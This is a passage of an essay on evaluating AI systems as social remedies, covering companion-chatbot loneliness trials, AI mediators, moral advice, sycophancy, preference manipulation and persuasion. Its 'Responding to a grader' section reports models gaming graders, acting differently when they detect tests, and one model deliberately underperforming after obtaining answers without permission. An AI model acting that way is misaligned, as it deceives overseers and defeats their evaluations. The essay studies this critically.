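The drop after YouTube was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot helped about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger from the same website, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

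In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, their loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. A control group of 362 people only reported their loneliness once a day. They were lonelier than the chatbot users were just after a session, but their loneliness fell about as fast over the week. So the chatbot gave people some relief each day, but there is little sign that the relief built up.

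The way a chatbot talks also affects how much it reduces loneliness. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in one session, while a formal assistant running on the same language model reduced it by 2.1. People felt much more heard by the companion, and De Freitas and colleagues think this explains most of the difference.

Most longer trials have not found a lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the Replika group was no less lonely than the word-game group.

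A two-week trial with 296 first-year students gave a similar result, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Each day, one group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' moods more than the journal, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suspects that people also need a chance to give support.

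The comparison may have put Sam at a slight disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had briefly met in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, also notes that students have plenty of chances to meet people. A companion might help a housebound widower more.

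In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of these every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Warmth made people sadder when conversations ended and keener to have AI companionship in future, but after a month it had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

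PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer study with results in favour of companions. Participants followed a plan of deep conversations, psychological assessments and other activities with Replika. After one, three and five months, they were less lonely than a control group that had access to counselling and health education. But a structured programme like this is closer to a course of self-help than to ordinary use of a companion.

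### Relief after a session and loneliness among heavy users

The best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use comes from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to stop.

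*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, although an earlier version of the paper reported some advantages for the voices. In both versions, people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up worse on all four outcomes. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

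The result for heavy users is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to what the researchers assigned. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk for longer. A man whose marriage broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, without one causing the other. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely overall.

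Surveys that follow people for longer have the same weakness. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used chatbots more for company tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern appeared.

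In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The people who answered the second survey may differ from those who didn't, and people with few friends may use chatbots more because they have more free time.

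People can feel less lonely after a session with an AI companion even if heavy users are lonelier than light users. Suppose a woman's loneliness score is 60 every evening, falls to 53 after an hour with a companion, and returns to 60 by the next evening. Her neighbour scores 30 and rarely opens the app. A researcher who measures the woman before and after a session will find that the companion helps, while one who compares heavy and light users will find that heavy users are twice as lonely. Neither researcher will know how lonely she would be without the app. If the conversations have replaced phone calls to her sister, her usual score might have risen from 55 to 60, even though every session would still bring relief.

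Researchers can study the effects of AI by taking it away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software in their browsers blocked more than thirty services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was slightly larger. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

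This is causal evidence that AI can displace human contact, but it has limits. The participants knew they were giving something up and may have expected to feel better. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who rely mainly on a chatbot for company.

The causal evidence on AI companions supports short-term relief from loneliness. The evidence of long-term harm is mostly correlational, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, concludes that nobody has yet measured such harm as a causal effect across the population. Loneliness scores also leave out some of what people want from company. A widower could get the same score whether he feels less lonely because of an app or because a neighbour now has his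 spare key and would notice if he fell.

### Mediators for political disagreement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions owe their legitimacy to free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in the journal Science in 2024, after experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It works in five steps:

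1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks the most promising ones.
4. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group chooses a final statement in the same way.

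Unlike the reward models used to train chatbots, this one makes a separate prediction for each member.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. This is a real but modest advantage, since 50% would mean no overall preference. The human mediators were also ordinary participants. An experienced professional might have done better, though few towns could afford to hire one for every dispute.

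According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The paper describes the main opportunity as mediation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable", rather than mediation of superhuman quality. The fairness claim rests partly on evidence that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

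Whether that extra weight is a fault depends on what one thinks a group statement is for. If four people want a hostel for refugees and one doesn't, a proportional statement would give the objector about a fifth of the influence. Someone who wants a summary of opinion would want that, but someone who wants a compromise might give the objector more, because she is the one who has to be won over.

People can also approve the same statement while disagreeing about what it commits them to. Both sides of the town might sign a promise to welcome refugees "at a pace that local services can sustain" because one side takes this to mean fifty beds and the other none. The organisers could report near-unanimous support, but the argument would start again as soon as the council had to choose a number. The final statements in the experiments had no practical consequences, so participants did not have to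 agree on details of this kind.

A group that becomes less divided does not necessarily become wiser. People may have changed their minds because they learned why others disagreed, or because a fluent statement made one position sound reasonable. To find out which, researchers would have to ask participants to explain the opposing view and check whether they explain it better than before.

Some critics object to what AI deliberation systems are designed to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the statement people find most agreeable may undermine the kind of discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also connect such systems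 to technological solutionism, which they think takes the politics out of political questions and sidelines the organisations that normally stand between citizens and governments.

The objection about consensus seems right for some disputes and too strong for others. Flatmates who can't agree on a cleaning rota need one, and a machine that finds one they all accept helps them. But a group that opposes a pipeline may need to stay opposed until someone answers its objections. It also matters that members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls this "a very controlled form of deliberation", though it also says that writing criticisms can make people consider their reasons more carefully. A trial that measures only approval can't show what people lose by never facing their opponents in person.

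Other systems are meant to map a disagreement rather than resolve it. Organisers in Taiwan used one of these, Polis, for a public consultation on Uber in 2015. Participants vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote similarly. Officials can then see where the groups disagree and where they agree. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. Representatives would let many more people take part, but if only the representatives exchange arguments, the citizens have no occasion to change their own minds.

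### Moral advisers

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor". A user would tell it which moral principles she holds. It would collect the relevant facts and suggest the action that best fits those principles, without tiring or favouring her interests. They modelled it on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no stake in the outcome. Unlike the ideal observer, their advisor would start from the user's values rather than from values presented as correct.

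Such an adviser would suit a shopper who wants eggs from well-treated hens and will pay up to a pound more for them. But the daughter who can't decide between her father's safety and his independence has no settled principles to enter, and if the system decides how to weigh the two for her, it is no longer just applying her values.

People seem to sense the difference between checking that others follow a moral rule and making a moral decision. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people how much they would prefer an AI to a human. The average preference was about 47 points for checking and 34 for deciding. More people mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives when the job was checking.

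Readers often prefer a machine's moral reasoning to a person's when they don't know who wrote which. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and Fernandes showed American adults moral evaluations written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and by undergraduates. The readers rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked which were which, they guessed better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good.

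A tougher comparison gave a similar result. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from the later GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Advice from AI also changes what people think is right. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. When they showed people one of these answers, people's judgements moved towards it. Most still said they would have reached the same conclusion without the advice.

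*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a further experiment, which varied whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included reasons, and whether it appeared to come from ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". Advice influenced people about as much without reasons as with them, whether it seemed to come from ChatGPT or the moral advisor. People may simply have welcomed a way out of an unpleasant dilemma. If there is a right answer about the sacrifice, the advice must have moved one of the groups away from it.

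### Why high ratings are not evidence of good advice

A rating records how a reader reacted to an answer. Readers like answers that are clear, kind and thorough, and a mistaken answer can be all three. Developers have also used human ratings to train these models, partly so that they give answers people rate highly.

The clearest evidence that ratings can mislead comes from a trial of chatbot flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot for three weeks or use no chatbot. One version of the chatbot agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Users mostly discussed possibly unwise actions they were considering, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

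People found the agreeable version more helpful than the others and were more inclined to act on its advice, although its advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others. People who used it also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

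Self-centred advice isn't always bad. A woman who has lent her brother money six times may need someone to tell her to stop. To judge whether the advice was good, one has to look at her situation and weigh her interests against her brother's, which can't be done from her rating of the conversation.

In other fields, people can check an expert's reputation against events. A weather forecaster with a reassuring voice will lose her audience if it keeps raining on the days she calls dry. People can't check moral advice this way. If a daughter follows advice to move her father to a care home and he lives there safely but unhappily for five years, people will still disagree about whether the advice was right.

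Adding raters doesn't help if they share the same mistake. In 1955 most American readers would probably have given high marks to a columnist who told parents to send their gay son to a psychiatrist. Popularity doesn't show that a human expert's advice is right either, including Appiah's.

Ratings still have some value. Readers can notice that an answer leaves out the question of what the father wants, or gets the law wrong, and their verdict is worth more if they know the facts and have heard the best objections. Researchers could also check whether a model's advice changes when they change an irrelevant detail, such as the father's name. These tests can expose bad reasoning, but they can't establish that safety matters more than independence.

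### Outcomes, changing wants and life after the trial

A person judging a trial should find out who chose the outcome it measures. De Freitas and colleagues took their idea partly from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said that the app makes people less lonely. They measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, when an AI companion's benefit is likely to look greatest. This was not improper, but a lonely person might have chosen a different outcome, such as having someone to spend Christmas with.

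A company's involvement in a study doesn't by itself show whether the study measured a good outcome. OpenAI employees helped run the MIT trial, but it measured dependence and problematic use, which the company had little commercial reason to publicise. It is more useful to check whether the researchers registered their main outcomes before they saw the data and reported the ones that didn't change. Zhao and colleagues did both, and reported that giving up AI reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being.

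Users' wants can also change during a trial. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the participants in the MIT trial again. Before it began, 25.4% said they would choose AI to talk to about personal issues, and four weeks later 31.9% did. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

The share of people choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss personal topics, but barely moved among those assigned impersonal ones. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the difference.

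Some of these people may have learned that AI was better at listening than they had thought. Others may have come to expect less from their friends. A satisfaction survey at the end would count both as success, because it measures people's preferences after the system has influenced them. Asking people before the trial what they hope to gain, and judging the system by their answers, avoids part of the problem. It also helps to ask separately whether people enjoy a system and whether they feel they need it. Kirk and colleagues found that for 23% of participants, enjoyment fell over the month while distress at parting from the chatbot grew.

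Anyone judging a trial should also look at what happened after it ended. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is reassuring for anyone who feared that companions would quickly become addictive. But continued use is a poor sign of benefit, since the word games hadn't made anyone less lonely either. In the student trial, however, those who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, and they were also the ones it had helped.

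A fix that works only while people use it can still be worth having, as methadone is. But its sponsors have to show that it keeps working for as long as people need it, and most of these trials lasted a month or less. The equivalent test for a mediator would be to return to the town a year later, when the hostel has opened or the council has dropped the plan, and ask the people who signed the statement whether they still accept it.

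## Why AI fixes are harder to evaluate than earlier ones

Closing doors on streetcars were fairly easy for a city to evaluate. They worked the same way whether or not an inspector was on board, using them did not change how much passengers wanted to avoid falls, and other cities still ran open cars for comparison. A city that buys an AI system may have none of these advantages.

It can be hard to say why a trained model chose one action over another, and such models sometimes find solutions or fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Gabriel and Ghazavi still argue that in many ways AI isn't special, since earlier technologies also raised concerns about injustice, safety and unintended consequences.

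### Changing what users want

In the early 1970s, officials in Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard where a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones. An article in *Science* suggested that people could learn to enjoy such substitutes. In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1976) used the case to criticise analysts who took people's wants as given and calculated which environmental policy would best satisfy them. Tribe argued that big choices about the environment also change what people experience, and so what they want. If children grew up among plastic trees and never missed real ones, a survey of their wants would make the plastic look like a success.

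AI systems often change the preferences people use to judge them. Researchers call preferences that can be changed in this way influenceable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the standard model of an AI agent, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent tries to earn the highest total score. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. The same person can then score the same step differently at different times.

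Suppose a lonely man can choose between two companion chatbots. The engaging one talks all night and never disagrees with him. The restrained one says goodnight at eleven and asks whether he has rung his sister. He rates each out of 10. A month with the engaging one changes his ratings, but a month with the restrained one does not.

| Who is rating | Engaging companion | Restrained companion |
|---|---|---|
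| The man today, or after using the restrained companion | 4 | 7 |
| The man after a month with the engaging companion | 9 | 3 |

Each companion design changes its users, and the changed users approve of it. If a company surveyed its customers after a month, they would be happy with whichever companion it had sold them, and happier with the engaging one. Better surveys wouldn't help, because the customers' ratings are already sincere.

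Adding up his monthly ratings doesn't settle the matter either. The engaging companion earns 4 in the first month and 9 in each later month, while the restrained one earns 7 every month. The restrained companion leads by 14 to 13 after two months, but the engaging one leads by 22 to 21 after three, and its lead then grows by two points a month. Carroll and colleagues proved that in simple cases like this, an agent that maximises such a total will always do better by changing the person if it has enough time, as long as the changed person's average rating can be higher than the best the unchanged person would give, as 9 is higher than 7.

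They then compared eight notions of alignment, each of which is a rule about whose ratings a system should try to maximise. The table applies these rules to the lonely man over a year. It assumes that without a companion his wants would stay as they are, and that both selves would rate having no companion at 6. (The later self finds the reminders about his sister worse than silence.)

| Whose ratings count | Companion chosen | Main weakness of the rule |
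|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Engaging | Favours making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Engaging | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| The person at the start | Restrained | Can make early mistakes permanent |
| The person he would have become without the system | Restrained | Gives up on helping him to change for the better |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Restrained | May leave the system little to do |
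| The person at this moment, ignoring the future | Restrained | Makes systems less capable, and quick tricks still pay |
| One self that the designers think is right | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose that self |
| Every self he could become, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Neither | May allow only doing nothing |

Four of these rules choose the restrained companion, but they would look worse if the story changed slightly. If the man had already been using the engaging companion for a month when the designers asked him, the rule that follows what the person wants at the start would choose the engaging one and keep him attached to it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, when a choice becomes very hard to reverse. The same rule can push people into lives they will dislike. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition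 is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing can be the only acceptable choice. They also argue that common training methods already reward influence. A recommendation system that learns from clicks is trained on what users want at each moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to the rule that uses what the person wants at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have changed their judgement.

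The best objection to treating AI as a special case is that every important technology changes the values people use to judge it. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, gives the example of glass office doors, which lead people to expect openness at work and to value privacy less. Some of these changes are improvements. A good teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, and Carroll and colleagues accept that changing people may be the main point of a therapy chatbot. They add that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whether to serve a person's current or future values. Tribe himself thought that careful analysis was more useful because choices affect values, and people who relied on intuition might miss that effect.

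So influence is neither new nor always bad. But developers regularly adjust chatbots according to users' ratings, which nobody does with a glass door. If changing users raises those ratings, training will favour the change whether or not it is good for them. When a person's earlier and later ratings conflict, an evaluator should at least report both, and might also ask the person to explain the later one. A reason such as "I had never realised how much I needed to talk about my wife" deserves more weight than "I can't sleep without it".

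### Persuading the people who judge it

Users, voters and officials often decide whether to keep an AI system after talking to it or reading what it has written. A very persuasive system could win their approval without deserving it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. AI models changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for eight hours on average and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Of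 the people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI. They matched it only when it had to write short messages at human speed. Normally the AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. This let the AI fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits.

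Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. This would be a serious weakness in anyone evaluating a system by talking to it.

AI can also change what people do. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an evaluator can't assume that a finding about one company's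 model applies to another's.

Other results make the danger look smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 policy proposals on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more each. A simpler label had little effect.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

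These findings suggest that an evaluation is least reliable just after the evaluator has had a long conversation with the AI about the question to be decided. A town council that votes on an AI mediator the evening after trying it does so when the mediator's influence is strongest. Waiting a few months would remove most of that influence, and asking for a report from someone who has never talked to the mediator would avoid it.

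Persuasion isn't always a fault. If the mediator changes a councillor's mind by pointing out a real drawback of her plan, she has learned something, but she would need to check the drawback with another source.

### Responding to a grader or to the kind of task

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training can produce similar behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it.

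During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. They behave differently only when the grader makes mistakes or when there is no grader.

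*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

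An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

The study did not test the model that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. But companies are doing more of this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task.

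A model may also do worse work than it could. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained access to a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator can record an open refusal and decide whether she agrees with it, but unexplained poor work looks like a lack of ability.

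Reward-seeking can also vary with the kind of task. A model might optimize for the user's approval in ordinary conversation but for graders' approval when a task resembles its training. Nobody has shown that mediators behave this way, but if they do, a council that tested one on invented disputes couldn't be sure it would handle a real argument about a refugee hostel the same way.

People also behave differently when observed. Nurses wash their hands more often when somebody is watching, but hospitals can still measure hand-washing. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by comparing copies of one model. Developers can reasonably argue that they can manage the problem too, because they can inspect versions from the middle of training and make altered copies. A council that can only use the finished product has fewer ways to do so.

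### Having nobody left to compare

To know what a fix has done, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing how a person's wants develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They say the latter is often hard to establish in practice and recommend extra caution when it is.

Earlier fixes could lose their comparison groups as well. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water in 1945, and researchers planned to compare its children's teeth with those in nearby Muskegon for up to 15 years. The early results were good, so Muskegon added fluoride to its own water in 1951. But by then the researchers had compared the two cities for six years, and thousands of other towns still had no fluoride. By contrast, a company can release a chatbot to most of the world in a day,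 and more than a billion people now use AI.

A system can also affect people who don't use it. Suppose an AI companion lowers its users' loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale but also makes them call their friends less often. Once most of a town uses it, the drop in calls makes everyone 8 points lonelier, including people who don't use it. A researcher who compares users with non-users will find that users are 5 points less lonely, even though users are 3 points lonelier than before the companion was introduced and non-users are 8 points lonelier. To discover this increase, the researcher would have to compare whole towns, including at least one where few people use companions.

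The speed of AI development is a separate problem. Kudina recalls David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma that while a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what it will do, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. AI shortens the time between these two stages, and the product changes in the meantime. By the time Hackenburg and colleagues could report how much of their effects remained after ten months, Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models they had used. A council that waited for long-term evidence on a mediator might get it only after that version was no longer sold.

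This difficulty has been argued for more than measured, and there are ways around it. Researchers can pay people to stop using AI. One trial did this and found that stopping made regular users slightly less lonely. Companies also control who has access to their products, so they could release a new one in some towns before others. Facebook opened to one college after another from 2004, and economists later estimated from the order of openings that it had made students' mental health worse.

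People who give up AI for two weeks differ from people who never had it, because their friends still use it and they may have lost the habit of asking a colleague for help. A gradual release would give much better evidence, but a company would have to choose it before the launch, or a government would have to require it.

### Amplifying aims that conflict

A system can do exactly what each of its users wants and still make things worse, because people often want incompatible things. Hershock (2020), in *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, argues that earlier technologies passively carried out human intentions and values, while AI systems are "active and innovative amplifiers" of them. AI therefore also amplifies conflicts between those values.

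Suppose divorced parents disagree about where their son should spend the summer. They used to exchange three angry letters a year, because a good one took an evening to write. Now each has an AI assistant, and they exchange three a day. The letters are accurate, well argued and legally sound. Both parents would rate their assistant 9 out of 10, but an evaluator who averaged those ratings would miss how the conflict was affecting their son.

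Hershock thinks better tools can't solve problems of this kind. He distinguishes a tool, which people can choose not to use, from a technology, meaning all the practices that grow up around a tool, which nobody can really leave. A gun that fires only for its registered owner would prevent some accidents with children, but it wouldn't change the conditions that make hurting people from a distance seem reasonable. Likewise, a more polite letter-writing assistant might improve the parents' tone, but the mother couldn't safely stop replying while the father's assistant was still sending letters.

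Hershock most fears what he calls an "ethical singularity", a point after which people can no longer escape their conflicting values. He describes ethics as the art of correcting humanity's course, which takes sustained attention. Companies now compete for that attention and use AI to predict and satisfy people's desires. If this works too well, people may stop asking which desires are worth having, leaving nobody to make the evaluation.

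Hershock gives examples for this prediction but no measurements, and no way to tell how close such a point might be. His claim about amplification is easier to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest had equally persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. An evaluator who checked only for equal access would miss this.

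Hershock himself gives the most important reply, conceding that AI might speed up ethical discussion by making people feel the need for it sooner. The parents could give one assistant the school calendar and both sets of work shifts and ask it to suggest a fair plan for the summer. That would amplify their shared wish to end the argument. So AI does not have to make their conflict worse, but an evaluator could find out whether it had only by looking at the family instead of at each parent's satisfaction.

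### What testers can do with software

AI also has large advantages that no earlier social remedy offered. Rittel and Webber thought that every attempt to solve a wicked problem has lasting consequences. For example, a city can't easily undo a motorway after building it to see how it works. But a council can test an AI mediator on a thousand disputes before any resident uses it, then delete the results.

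Small faults are easier to detect across many cases. Suppose the council wants to know whether a mediator favours one side. A human mediator might handle 20 disputes a year. Even if she is fair, she could easily favour tenants over landlords in anywhere from 6 to 14 of them by chance. If she actually favours tenants 60% of the time, she will do so in about 12, which is within that range. Software can be tested on 1,000 recorded or invented disputes. If it is fair, it would be expected to favour tenants in about 470 to 530 of them. With the same bias as the human mediator, it would favour them in about 600, which is too many to attribute to chance.

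Testers can also change one thing at a time. They could give the software the same dispute twice, swapping only which side is rich, whereas a human mediator would remember the first version. Højmark and colleagues could compare two copies of one model that differed only in their training documents, which nobody could do with two people. Hackenburg and colleagues found the likely source of the AI's persuasiveness by slowing it down, but they could not speed up the debaters to write 294 words in a second.

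Software can keep complete records too. When an IUD programme or a reading method failed, investigators had to rely on what nurses or teachers remembered. With an AI system, they can read every conversation, find the reply that caused the harm and rerun the system from that point. If they find a remedy, the company can apply it to every copy overnight, whereas retraining ten thousand teachers takes years.

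Testers can examine a chatbot for something like character. Gabriel and Ghazavi say that calling a system compassionate makes a claim about what it would do in many different circumstances. An employer can observe a human carer in only a few of these, but testers can put a chatbot through thousands, including ones too rare or too cruel to arrange for a person.

These methods largely solve the old problem that a social remedy gets only one trial, and they make it much easier to work with a system that nobody fully understands. An evaluator can rely on a drug without knowing exactly how it works if enough trials have shown what it does. Testing also helps against persuasion by the system, because someone who has never talked to it can check its claims against the records.

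Testing is less informative when a system changes its behaviour because it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised even their tests for reward-seeking and adjusted their answers. A model's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. In one set of tests, o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Testers can make their cases more realistic or use records of real conversations, but they can't be certain that a model would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test.

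Developers can copy software but not the people who use it. A company can randomly assign different versions of an AI companion to a million users and learn which version leaves them least lonely, but this wouldn't show whether they would have been better off with no companion, or what happened to their friends. Conflicts between users are somewhat easier to test. Developers could have a hundred assistants work for simulated parents who disagree and see whether the number of letters rises, though simulated parents don't get tired or ashamed as real ones do.

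Testing also cannot settle which of the lonely man's ratings should count. A company could measure precisely how far a month with the engaging companion changes what people want, but it would still have to decide whether to use the man's initial rating of 4 or his final rating of 9. Ethics has no set of known correct answers to check that decision against.

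## Deciding whether to leave value questions to AI

If ethics has no set of correct answers to consult, a capable enough AI might be able to produce one. People could then look up what is good instead of arguing about it, which would make this the most ambitious technological fix of all. Serious proposals are less crude. In the main ones, the AI would work out what people themselves would conclude if they could think about the question properly.

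### Working out what people would want

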